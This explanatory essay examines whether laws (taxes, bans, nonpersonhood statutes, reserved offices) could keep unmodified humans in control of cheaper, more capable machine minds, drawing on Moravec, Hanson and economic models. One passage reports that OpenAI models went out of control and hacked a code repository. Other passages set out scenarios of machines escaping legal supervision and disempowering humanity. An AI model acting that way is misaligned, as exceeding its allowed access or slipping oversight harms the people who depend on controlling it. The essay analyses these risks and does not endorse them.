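# Can Unmodified Humans Stay in Control of More Capable Machine Minds by Law?

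## What is being asked, and where did the question come from?

Human primacy means that humans make, or can overrule, the decisions that shape society. Since at least the 1990s, roboticists, economists and philosophers have asked what would happen to it if machines could do people's mental work better and for less money. One answer is that humans could stay in charge by law. Legislatures could bar machines from owning property, voting or holding office, or tax them to support people. The dispute is over whether such laws would last, and what would happen to people if the laws did not.

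### Terms

An unmodified human is a biological person whose brain has not been enhanced or copied into a computer. The qualifier matters because people who changed themselves enough might keep pace with the machines. A machine mind is an artificial system or brain emulation that can do a person's mental work.

An emulation, also called an upload or "em", is software that reproduces the structure of one particular human brain. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) described how one might be made. Scientists would first learn to model small units of the brain, such as synapses or single cells, well enough to predict how each unit's state changes. They would then take a real brain apart, record every unit's state and connections, and run the whole model on a computer. They wouldn't need to know how the brain thinks. Hanson compared the job to porting a program to a new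 machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program. An emulation would therefore start out with a person's memories and motives, whereas a designed system has whatever motives its makers manage to give it.

Legal fiat is protection or authority that a group has because the law grants it, regardless of what the group could earn or defend on its own. *Human by Law*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cites a small existing example, a Rhode Island rule that grocery stores must staff at least one checkout for every three self-checkouts. A cashier there may have a job only because of the rule. Human primacy by legal fiat would extend this arrangement to a whole civilisation, so that people kept offices, votes and property they could no longer win or hold without the law.

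### Ruling, living well and surviving

Suppose machine minds enlarge the world economy a thousandfold, and people own 1% of it and receive 1% of its income. Their combined income would be ten times what the whole world earns today. They would be rich and safe, but they would not be in control, because machines would decide what to do with the other 99%, which laws to pass and where civilisation goes next.

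The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes these losses in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024). He uses "disenfranchisement" for humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, and "incapacitation" for people's loss of the capacity to build a flourishing life, with food, shelter, friendships and some meaning in it. He also uses "domination" for illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach who trains a team with its consent has power over the players but doesn't disempower them. In the 1% economy, humans are completely disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Bales sets extinction aside but notes that disenfranchisement would remove a safeguard against it, because many decisions now rest with people who care whether humanity continues.

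Human primacy also requires less than democracy does. By Bales's definition, humanity keeps its influence even if one dictator holds all of it, so a law could preserve human primacy and still leave almost every human powerless.

Holding office does not guarantee influence either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts effective human agency on a scale from 0 to 1 and warns that people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence. It uses "permanent disempowerment" only for cases in which people have lost meaningful influence and have permanently lost every realistic means of restoring it. Plain disempowerment, a loss of influence over society's course, could in principle be temporary.

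Control of money is similarly ambiguous. *Controlling the capital after AGI*, by the research group Epoch AI, considers the period after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match people across the whole range of mental tasks. It separates control of capital from control of the income that capital produces. A universal basic income, at one end of the range it considers, gives citizens very little control of the capital itself, so somebody else still chooses what to build.

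### How machine minds differ from earlier rivals

Earlier rivals for power were other people, who took about twenty years to grow up, slept, aged, and needed roughly as much food and land as anyone else.

In Hanson's account, a copy of an upload who practises contract law could start practising it at once, without first going through childhood. The upload population could grow as fast as factories made brains and bodies, provided someone paid for them. Backups would let a mind outlive its hardware. Hanson saw that "one man, one vote" might need substantial modification in such a world. Otherwise, anyone who could afford enough copies could create their own electorate.

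The growth might also be sudden. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) pointed out in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* that if cheap hardware were already plentiful when the software arrived, its owners could start thousands or millions of minds at once and then send each improvement to all of them. Machines with a common design might also coordinate better than people do. With these advantages, they could have more influence than humans without being cleverer.

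Hanson estimated the speed and running costs of an upload in a human-shaped body about 7 millimetres tall. It would think and move some 260 times faster than a person and consume about 16 watts. He assumed nanomechanical computers that did not exist, so his example illustrates a possibility and is not a prediction. On those numbers, such an upload would have 130 years of thinking time during six months of parliamentary debate and use about 70 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Hanson thought billions of them could live and work in one high-rise building, given enough power and cooling. Much smaller advantages would still matter. Sotala and Yampolskiy observe that a machine only twice as fast as any human would win every mental contest with a deadline, other things being equal.

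### Moravec's retirement plan

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that free competition would drive humans extinct even if no machine attacked anyone. The argument alarmed the computer scientist Bill Joy, who quoted a passage from Moravec's book *Robot* in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). The passage describes how northern placental mammals displaced almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years after a land bridge joined the Americas. Moravec wrote that robots would affect humans in the same way in a completely free market. Robot industries would bid against each other for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford the necessities of life. But markets are not completely free, because governments tax them, and Moravec thought taxes on robot labour could support humans in high style, "perhaps for a long while".

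Moravec had worked out the arrangements some years earlier in *The Age of Robots* (1993). He argued that farm and factory workers buy services from everyone else but the robots that replace them buy none, so money accumulates in the automated industries while service workers run short of customers. Shareholders would still collect dividends, but Moravec doubted that a voting majority would tolerate a hereditary class of idle owners, and he expected voters to change the system. Governments could tax the robot companies, pay out the money as pensions, and gradually lower the retirement age to birth.

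The companies would have legal personhood, as corporations already do, so they could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. They would have no vote and no right to life, so a company that could not pay its taxes or please its human customers would go out of business. The main job of human voters would be to protect their pensions.

Moravec proposed to build the law into the companies' motives so that they would have no wish to cheat, rather than rely on punishment to keep them obedient. The built-in law would perhaps be all of corporate law plus human rights provisions. He allowed for a period of tuning, since the companies might find creative readings of the rules. "Police" clauses would lead law-abiding companies to cut off a rogue company's services or suppress it by force. Antitrust clauses would make overgrown companies split up, and other clauses would limit the powers companies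 could sell to people.

People would face restrictions as well. Moravec would have let them improve their health, strength, intelligence and lifespan within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted to go further would have to give up legal standing as a human being, including the pension, the vote, police protection and the right to live on Earth, in return for a payment large enough to set up a home in space. Being human would thus become a legal status with privileges, and someone would have to enforce the limits on people as well as police the machines.

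Under this plan people survive and live very well, but it is much less clear that they rule. Moravec expected the companies to model human psychology in detail and steer their customers with subtle cues, as adults redirect toddlers. Those customers are also the voters who set the taxes. Voters also couldn't set taxes as high as they liked, because communities that taxed too heavily would drive the companies away.

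Platt raised another objection in *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview with Moravec for *Wired*. He said the police clauses were a second set of rules for robots that had broken the first, and the whole system looked unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how people made the machines and the corporate laws that controlled them, and he called that work the most important thing humanity would ever do. He did not expect the system to hold forever. Companies that lost their human supervision in space would escape it, and Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, offered humans only a comfortable retirement before they faded away. This did not distress him, since he thought of the machines as humanity's children.

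### Hanson and the "machine-people"

Hanson's essay is about emulations. He expected that copying them would push wages down while total wealth rose, and he asked how voters and politicians would react. They already lost their composure over foreign workers, he argued, and "machine-people" with strange values would be far stronger competition. Governments might forbid uploading or restrict copying. Hanson thought a ban in some countries would only delay the transition until another country went ahead, and that even a world government might fail to stop covert copying. If politicians had to act, he thought they would do better to tax uploads and copies and pay the proceeds to the people who lost out, though he conceded that political systems often fail to reach such bargains.

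He relied on integration to keep the peace. Groups that work, trade and lend together rarely try to overthrow one another, he argued, while segregated classes and slaves have rebelled. Especially heavy taxes on uploads, or laws that treated them as property, might therefore be unwise. He thought people who chose not to become widely copied uploads should get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage".

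Moravec wanted machines to remain permanently without a vote, while Hanson thought excluding them was itself a danger. They disagreed partly because they had different kinds of machine in mind. Moravec saw little wrong with keeping superior machines in bondage, because enslaving a human takes force and constant vigilance, whereas a manufacturer can build a robot that enjoys the role. That reasoning does not cover emulations, which inherit human motives. For designed systems, it holds only if the manufacturer is skilled enough to build such a robot. In a footnote, Hanson extended his warning from emulations to any AI capable of wanting to revolt.

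### The argument in steps

Put together, these worries make a general argument that human primacy by legal fiat would not last:

1. Machine minds outcompete unmodified humans at almost all work, including the work of governing and defending a country.
2. People's labour and skill then give them no leverage, and only law protects their power.
3. Law depends on power, interests and moral belief. Someone must be able to enforce it, those who run the state must gain something from it, and enough people must think it right.
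4. Power, interests and moral belief all shift towards the machines.

The conclusion is that the legal protection weakens, however carefully lawyers drafted it.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that AGI able to substitute fully for human labour would push wages down by acting like an enormous increase in the supply of workers. As of December 2026, the strongest public models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

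The best-known form of the claim about power is gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence through many small delegations to machines, without anyone seizing power. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, summarises Kulveit and colleagues' version, in which people become less able to keep the economy and culture in line with human values as machines displace them from roles in both.

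On interests, *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, compares a future automated state to oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. It argues that a government funded by oil, or by taxes on AI capital, does not need its citizens' work and so loses its incentive to look after them. The paper adds that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty, which does not describe Saudi Arabia well. Moravec had used Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates as evidence for the opposite view, because their rulers spread the oil wealth broadly and citizens lived comfortably. The Gulf monarchies are decent evidence that a state can support citizens whose labour it does not need, but they give no reason to think those citizens will govern it.

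Moral belief is the hardest of these to forecast. Moravec predicted that people would have few qualms about keeping machines in bondage. Hanson pointed out that an upload must act as if it had feelings, because it behaves like the person it came from, and that many people would therefore believe it had them. Some people already no longer see human primacy as something to defend. One reader, commenting on the essay *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, expects humanity to lose influence even in a peaceful transition and does not consider that necessarily bad.

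The argument's weakest assumption is that machines with power would use it against the law. If Moravec's engineers succeeded, stronger machines would instead enforce human privileges more firmly. Sotala and Yampolskiy, who reviewed his plan among many others, thought such plans could work only in this way. Humans could not enforce the law themselves, so somebody would first have to build machines with the right values, and the two reviewers concluded that research should concentrate on that.

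## What happens to human income and wealth when machine minds are cheaper?

Most people live on their pay. Wages account for about 60% of all income, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted in a June 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell. The rest goes to the owners of land, buildings, machines and companies. If machine minds could do the same work for less, people would have to rely much more on what they owned. Whether they could live on it would depend on how far wages fell and who owned the machines.

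### Wages when workers can be copied

Hanson considered the case of an emulated contract lawyer. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She keeps her job, her spouse and her belongings, and the copy starts with nothing. If she doesn't care whether there are more people like her, she will agree as long as the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, she can agree even if the copy has to borrow the money for its own brain and body, because it can repay the loan and still get by.

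Each copy the uploaded lawyer makes of herself adds to the supply of contract lawyers, so pay falls a little. She keeps making copies until pay drops to the lowest amount she will accept for one. The other lawyers cannot stop this by refusing to copy themselves. Hanson's argument requires only a few uploads willing to make copies, provided there are enough that they couldn't conspire to keep pay up. Many of the original lawyers would lose their work even though the total number of lawyers had risen, and a large fraction of that total would be copies of one woman. If no upload was trained in a trade, lenders would finance copies to learn it.

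Most people today would refuse to make copies that had to live at bare subsistence, but Hanson thought this reluctance would not hold wages up for long. Uploads who accept low pay would multiply, and lenders would seek them out because they are the most likely to repay. Pay would then approach the machine's subsistence wage, which covers its hardware, power and upkeep. Hanson did not expect uploads to end up as poor as possible, since they would keep any spending that made them more productive in the long run. He also measured wages per unit of output, so a very fast upload could earn a tolerable yearly income while charging less per contract than any human could.

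In an economy of humans, wages can't stay below subsistence for long. Epoch AI explains that if they fall that low, workers die, labour becomes scarce and pay recovers. Machine minds that can replace any worker remove this lower limit. Suppose a person needs $20 a day to live and a machine that does the same work costs $2 a day to run. If workers starve, factories can build more machines, so labour doesn't become scarce and pay can keep falling towards $2.

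Designed systems don't have to consent to copying, so their owners decide whether to copy them. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) calls such systems "artificial labour". They do the work of employees, but people can build, accumulate and own them like any other capital. Whether a machine is owned makes no difference to the human lawyer who has lost her job, but it greatly affects who gets rich, because an owned machine's earnings go to its owner, while a free emulation keeps its own.

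Hanson expected some delays, because early uploads would lack ordinary bodies, people learn most jobs by working alongside colleagues, and a large family of copies might be short of new ideas. He thought janitors' jobs would be safe for longer than programmers'. But the supply of machine labour is already growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, across benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill. It also estimates that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million copies of a frontier model at once. A copy of a current model can't replace a worker in every job, but these figures give an idea of how fast the number of machine workers could grow once a model can.

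### Comparative advantage and the horses

A common reply is that people would still have a comparative advantage in something, meaning some job they could do while giving up less other work than a machine would. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or mend 10 coats, and a person can write one report or mend one coat. The machine is better at both, but it gives up ten reports for each coat it mends, while the person gives up only one. The person is therefore better off mending coats and trading them for reports, because an hour of mending can bring in up to ten reports and an hour of writing produces only one.

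Both sides gain from this trade. Now suppose an hour of machine time costs ten cents. Competition brings the price of ten mended coats down to ten cents, and the person earns one cent an hour. The principle of comparative advantage still holds, but it doesn't guarantee that a person can eat on that wage, which depends on what a cent buys. Food would get cheaper too if machines grew it, but only up to a point, because farming takes land and energy that machines could use for something else.

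The economic historian Gregory Clark uses horses as an example of workers whose wage fell below their upkeep. In a passage quoted in *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, he says the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901. Railways had already taken over long-distance haulage and steam engines drove the machinery, but horses still ploughed fields, pulled wagons and canal boats, and worked in the pits. After the internal combustion engine arrived, their number fell to fewer than two million by 1924. Clark observes that there was always a wage at which every horse could have stayed in work, but it was "so low that it did not pay for their feed."

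By 1900, horses had kept finding work through more than a century of industrialisation, but anyone who predicted from that record that they would continue to do so would have been badly wrong. The comparison with people is imperfect because horses owned nothing and had no other income when their work lost its value. Their customers also only wanted the hauling done, whereas people sometimes pay extra for a human to do the work.

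Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, has studied this second difference. In his interview with Patel, he described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. When there was only one print, they bid much more if a person had made it than if an AI had. When there were 500, the price of the human-made print dropped a lot, and the price of the AI-made one didn't change. Imas thinks buyers were paying for a connection with the artist. Jobs could survive if customers cared enough about having a human there. A doctor, for example, might leave the paperwork to machines but still deliver the diagnosis. Imas offered this as a scenario rather than a prediction, because economists lack data on how much people would pay for the human part and in how many jobs.

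Trammell doubted that such work would keep a large share of spending. He suggested that a Mongolian economist centuries ago might have predicted that people would eventually have all the horses, yurts and yogurt they wanted and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share. Patel added that only humans want a human barista. Money that people spend on machine-made goods flows out of the human economy, and the machines have no reason to spend it on coffee served by a person. If that is right, such work mostly passes money between humans, and in the long run it can't replace human ownership because the buyers need income from what they own to pay for it.

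### Whether wages would actually fall

Several economists have modelled an economy in which machines can do everything, and some find that wages rise. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that a finite amount of computing power can replicate any job and that computing power grows without limit. It calls work "bottleneck" if it must expand for the economy to keep growing, as food and energy production must, and calls other work, such as crafts or hospitality, "supplementary". Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them.

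The wage in this model comes from a simple substitution. Let α be the computing power needed to do one unit of a worker's job, and let A be the output that the economy gets from one more unit of computing power. A person who does the job frees α units of computing power for other uses, so the work is worth

wage = A × α.

No employer would pay a person more than it costs to have a computer do the same work. People in supplementary jobs earn less than that, because firms would automate those jobs if they paid more.

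This ceiling is above zero, and it does not fall just because thinking takes less computing power. If every job came to need half as much computing power, α would halve, but each unit of computing power would produce twice as much, so A would double and the wage would stay the same. Workers lose when machines get better at their job faster than at other jobs. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* shows this pattern in its most extreme case, where GDP is 32% higher by 2030. Compared with a world without AI, wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower and wages in other occupations grow faster.

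Restrepo also argues that total wages must end up higher than they were before any automation. If they were lower, a representative group of workers could move to a zone without AI, produce what people used to produce, and earn the old wage. A competitive economy would already have made any rearrangement that raised output, so total wages can't be below that level. But wages would still shrink toward zero as a share of the economy. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and up to 10^54 for all the computers that might eventually exist. On the higher estimate for the brain, those computers would have about 10^26 times the computing power of eight billion brains.

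People in the no-AI zone would need land, energy and minerals, and would have to bid for them against everyone else. Restrepo concedes that his argument fails if such resources are scarce, though he thinks AI would help to expand their supply. For this and other reasons, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, consider the benefit to workers "much less assured". They point out that Restrepo compares full automation with none, whereas work today is already partly automated and workers could lose as the rest is automated. They also question whether computing power will keep growing. Annual gains in processor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, and one study they cite estimated that people would remain cheaper for many computer vision tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating those tasks halved every year. Epoch AI has measured much faster price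 falls since 2023, which weakens this objection, at least for mental work.

Wages and labour's share of income can move in opposite directions. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds a separate threshold for each. More AI lowers labour's share whenever firms can substitute AI for labour easily enough (an elasticity of substitution above 1), but wages may still rise because the whole economy produces more. In the paper's baseline case, a 10% increase in AI capital cuts labour's share by about 1%.

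*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. When automation is slow, speeding it up makes wages grow faster. At intermediate speeds, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. If machines take over tasks faster than the economy can build up capital, wages stop growing and labour's share of income goes to zero. Korinek's talk *The Economics of Transformative AI* accordingly predicts that wages will probably benefit for a while and then collapse after some threshold, so workers could easily mistake the early gains for evidence that no collapse will follow.

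*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a reply to Restrepo, shows how labour could keep a fixed share of income forever. In its model, production multiplies mental work by physical work, and machines can never do one essential physical task at any price. Human workers then keep whatever share of income goes to physical work. The mathematics is fine, but the result comes from dropping Restrepo's assumption that machines can do everything, and few physical tasks seem likely to stay beyond machines forever.

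Matthew Barnett's analysis for Epoch AI is the most pessimistic of these. If nobody can make more land, then doubling the number of workers and machines less than doubles output, and each worker adds less than before. Better technology can offset this effect for a long time but not indefinitely. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding more machines lowers wages. In January 2025, Barnett guessed that there was a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below human subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He stressed that these guesses are about wages, not welfare.

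The models that allow full automation fairly consistently predict that pay would become a small part of total income. Their predictions of how much that pay would buy differ, mainly because they differ on how soon land, energy and materials become scarce.

### Living on capital

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect wages to collapse and most people to become vastly better off anyway, because people also have income from investments and other sources. The three founded a company that builds automation, so they have an interest in this being true. Hanson had made a similar claim in 1994: with total wealth rising, people who never became uploads could stop working and get "richer and richer". He attached several conditions:

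- Most people hold a similar mix of assets, including shares in the firms that lend to uploads.
- A large enough part of upload wages goes to repaying those loans. Hanson thought competition between uploads would achieve this.
- Lenders can discourage default, for example by refusing credit to every copy of an upload who has deliberately defaulted, or by lending to the whole family of copies together.
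- The law permits such loans and lets people spread their risks, perhaps by exchanging part of their future wages for shares in a mutual fund.
- People actually diversify. Hanson worried that many wouldn't, and would later demand that politicians fix their mistake.

Loans matter so much here because a free emulation owns its earnings, so humans profit from its work only as its creditors, landlords or suppliers. Owners of designed systems can profit from those systems' work without lending, renting or selling anything to them.

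The United States is far from meeting the condition that people hold a similar mix of assets. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) report that about 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42% owned no shares as of 2022. The richest 1% of households hold 54% of publicly traded shares, and the poorest half hold 1%. Real estate, usually a home, makes up about half of what the poorest half own. Trammell and Patel think an ordinary house is almost uniquely unsuited to an automated economy, since it doesn't help to make computers, robots or energy. Small investors may also be unable to buy shares in the fastest-growing firms. Private companies' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% in recent figures.

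Trammell and Patel argue that automation would also remove the force that has kept inherited wealth in check. When the rich accumulated more capital, each unit of it earned less and workers became more valuable, because a worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer. Robots that can use the hammers themselves would end this. Wealth would then go increasingly to those who start out richest, save the most and take the right amount of risk. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person gets everything, might reach 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Poor countries would suffer as well, because they have caught up by combining underused labour with imported equipment.

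Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that capital's share of income can rise without reaching 100%. Investors keep adding capital only while it earns enough to cover depreciation and compensate them for waiting. Rapid progress makes last year's hardware obsolete, so depreciation might be 30% a year. If investors also require 3% for waiting, capital would have to return 33% a year for accumulation to continue forever, however much capital already existed. If returns fell below that, accumulation would stop, perhaps with capital taking 70% of income and labour 30%.

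This is a good objection to treating a zero labour share as inevitable. Restrepo avoids it only by assuming that computing power grows without limit. But Albrecht also says that labour would be worthless if machines were perfect substitutes for it. That doesn't follow in Restrepo's model, because a worker who saves scarce computing power still earns the value of the computing power saved. And a labour share of 30% would do little for people who now own nothing if their skills had lost their value.

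### How the human share shrinks

Even people who invest well could own less and less of the world. Let H be the wealth that humans hold and M the wealth that machines hold, and suppose both earn a return r. Humans spend a fraction c of their wealth each year. Machines reinvest everything left after their running costs. Then

H(t) = H₀ × e^((r − c)t)

M(t) = M₀ × e^(rt)

and dividing one by the other gives

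H(t)/M(t) = (H₀/M₀) × e^(−ct).

The return cancels out of the ratio, so faster growth does not protect the human share. If humans begin with 95% of all wealth, the ratio starts at 19 to 1 and reaches 1 to 1 when e^(ct) = 19, after about 2.94/c years. If humans spent 3% of their wealth a year, their share would fall to 50% after about 98 years and to 1% after about 250. If they spent 30% a year, it would fall to 50% after about 10 years and to 1% after about 25. Spending 30% a year would be ruinous today, but Trammell and Patel expect returns many times higher than 5% after full automation, and people earning 50% a year might well spend 30%.

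Humans needn't become poorer as their share of wealth falls. If they earned a return of 10% and spent 3% of their wealth, that wealth would be about 960 times its starting level by the time their share had fallen to half. It is a separate question whether people would still have much say in how society is run with half the world's wealth, or with 1% of it.

In the formula, people's spending rises in step with their wealth. If they instead spent a fixed amount each year, equal to 3% of their initial wealth, and earned a 10% return, the human share would settle at about 93%. Humanity as a whole is unlikely to hold its spending fixed, but some families might, and trusts can stop heirs from spending the capital. Over time these families would own most of the wealth humans still had, so the average human spending rate would drop and the dilution would slow.

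The human share of wealth would fall faster if machines earned better returns than people. If people spent 3% and earned returns three percentage points lower than the machines', their share would fall to half in 49 years instead of 98. A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay thinks this gap in returns is the main danger, because new kinds of capital would appear faster than ordinary investors could buy into them and AIs would know more about what was worth buying. The commenter thinks the human share of capital would then go to roughly zero.

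This dilution can happen only if the law lets machines, or firms that no human owns, hold property. If every asset has a human owner, M is zero however productive the machines are, and patient people would gain at the expense of other people. Human and machine ownership may be hard to separate, because some property already has no individual owner. Trammell and Patel expect foundations and charitable trusts to receive a growing share of income, and a foundation that machines managed for their own purposes would count as a machine owner in the formula. The formula leaves out taxes on machine wealth, which could slow or reverse the dilution, and expropriation, which could make it sudden.

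### Land and energy

A falling share of wealth can hurt people even as they get richer, because some things, such as land, don't become more plentiful as the economy grows. If a family's income doubles while rents triple, it can rent only two-thirds as much land as before.

For humanity as a whole, suppose people receive a fraction h of world income and spend a fraction f of that on natural resources, including land and energy. Suppose also that payments for natural resources make up a fraction s of world income. People can then rent a fraction

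f × h / s

of the world's natural resources. Trammell and Patel put s at around 5% today. If humans had 1% of world income and spent half of it on resources, they could rent 10% of the total, which might be plenty. But Trammell and Patel expect s to rise towards 100% if the economy approaches the limits of technology and fills the world with solar panels and robot factories. The same people, spending the same half of their income, could then rent only 0.5%. Humans now farm far more than 0.5% of the Earth's land.

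Moravec had the same worry about robots outbidding people, and Barnett applies it to food, since farmland's materials and space can also support computers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined that most humans in such a world would be idle and live on meagre savings or state subsidies, surrounded by anti-ageing medicine and other technology they couldn't afford. The host of *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group on Bostrom's book, found this unlikely and replied that people would do quite well if they had some capital, didn't lose too much of it to theft or trickery, and didn't have too many children.

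The host's reply is reasonable for people whose capital keeps pace with rents. Land is the safest such capital, because an owner of farmland gains from the same price rise that hurts a tenant. Restrepo says that even where land is so scarce that his argument about wages fails, the sum of wages and rents across the whole economy still rises. That doesn't help someone who has only wages. Most homeowners don't have much protection either, since the value of a house comes mainly from the building and from being near other people. At current prices, the median American house, worth about $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. A homeowner who made that trade could still eat if wages collapsed and rents soared, unless the government began to tax the pasture based on what a data centre would pay for it.

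## Which laws could keep humans in charge, and which exist?

The homeowner who bought pasture would be safe only while the law recognised her title and taxed it lightly. Other people whose work had lost its value would also depend on the law, as would voters who wanted a say in what machines do. Legislators could try to protect them in five ways.

| Instrument | What it protects | What it costs |
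|---|---|---|
| Banning superior machines | Wages and human authority, for as long as nobody builds the machines | The wealth, medicine and science that the machines would have produced |
| Denying machines legal personhood | Human ownership of property | Possible injustice, if some machines have moral status |
| Reserving jobs and decisions for humans | The pay of whoever holds the job, and authority if that person really decides | Higher prices, and more mistakes once machines have better judgement |
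| Reserving votes and offices for humans | Authority | Worse government, if machines would have governed better |
| Taxing machines to support humans | Income | Some growth, and dependence on whoever sets the tax |

### Bans on building superior machines

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligent AI in the United States. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

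The first definition covers almost any machine that could replace workers in general, so it would protect jobs as well as governments. A prosecutor could argue that it even covers some models already on sale. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

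A narrower American bill would let the federal government order the shutdown of AI models that threaten the public. According to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), a Democrat and a Republican introduced it in July, after OpenAI admitted that its models had gone out of control and hacked into a major code repository.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence on 8 September 2026. The non-profit ControlAI drafted the text. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police, a list that omits Parliament and the courts.

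This definition protects human authority much better than human income. A machine that did every office job in Britain for pennies but posed no threat to the police or the army would not meet it. The bill would also make it a crime to work towards superintelligence, including by automating AI research or trying to make systems materially better at hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money or developing dangerous technology without human direction. Banning improvements in a machine's ability to acquire money comes close to banning machines that can run a business by themselves. Good intentions would be no defence, and offenders could go to prison for life.

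The British bill to ban superintelligent AI is unlikely to pass. Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law (Out-Law, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). Figueiredo (2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*) reported that ministers would not support this one, though they were exploring narrower measures.

A successful ban would only have to stop people from building a powerful machine, not restrain one that already existed. Even that is hard when another country might go ahead. But under one clause of the American bill, the new agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so officials would have to destroy a system that, by the bill's definition, might be able to overthrow the government.

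### Denying machines legal personhood

If a machine cannot be a legal person, it cannot own anything, and whatever it earns belongs to somebody else. M would then stay at zero in the formula for the human share of wealth.

Idaho passed the first American law of this kind in 2022, and Utah the second in 2024. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, describes both laws as a backlash against campaigns for the rights of animals and nature. AI was not their sponsors' main concern. Tammy Nichols, who sponsored Idaho's bill, told senators that the farm industry had brought the issue to her. Nobody in Idaho was seeking personhood for animals, rivers or machines, and she called her bill "proactive". One of her examples was a planned brothel in Texas whose robot workers were supposedly about to get workers' rights. Her first draft denied personhood to all "animals", which would have included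 people, so she had to submit a corrected version.

Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) denies personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects, but lets companies keep theirs. Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) has a longer list, which includes weather and astronomical objects, and forbids courts, local councils and the state legislature to grant personhood to anything on it. A later legislature could still repeal the Utah law by an ordinary vote. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, has also challenged it in court, and the group's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) calls the law vague and unconstitutional.

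Utah defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens* and doesn't define AI. A court would probably classify an emulation of a Utah lawyer as AI or an inanimate object, even if it remembered voting there. Tennessee's bill leaves less doubt because it excludes any "software program" from the definition of a person, according to LegiList's *SB 837* (2026).

It is less clear whether Tennessee's bill is in force. AI Law Wiki's *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed it in April, but The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed it as pending in June. The Regulatory Review counts at least nine states that have introduced or enacted laws against AI personhood, consciousness or moral status. It includes North Dakota among those that enacted one, which is misleading because, as Liebman shows, legislators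 there removed the prohibition before passing the bill in 2023 and left only a general definition of "person".

Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but it seems to have stalled. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) described a law on AI in schools as one of the state's only AI regulations, and quoted a legislator, Maynard, who hoped to revive some of his own AI proposals. Bills were also pending in South Carolina, Washington, Ohio and Missouri.

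The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, introduced in 2025, is much more detailed than the laws in Idaho and Utah. It would bar AI from marrying, serving as a company director or manager, or owning land, bank accounts, intellectual property or digital assets. Whatever an AI system produced would belong to the person responsible for the system, and owners and users would be liable for harm the AI did. The bill was still in committee in spring 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*. *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers* (Didonna, 2026) describes a Missouri version with similar bans, which reached a Senate committee hearing in March.

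The liability clauses address one of the main worries about AI personhood. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* reports that lawmakers and legal experts fear companies could use personhood to evade responsibility for what their systems do. That concern is sensible for today's machines, because if a delivery robot hits a cyclist, somebody with money should have to pay.

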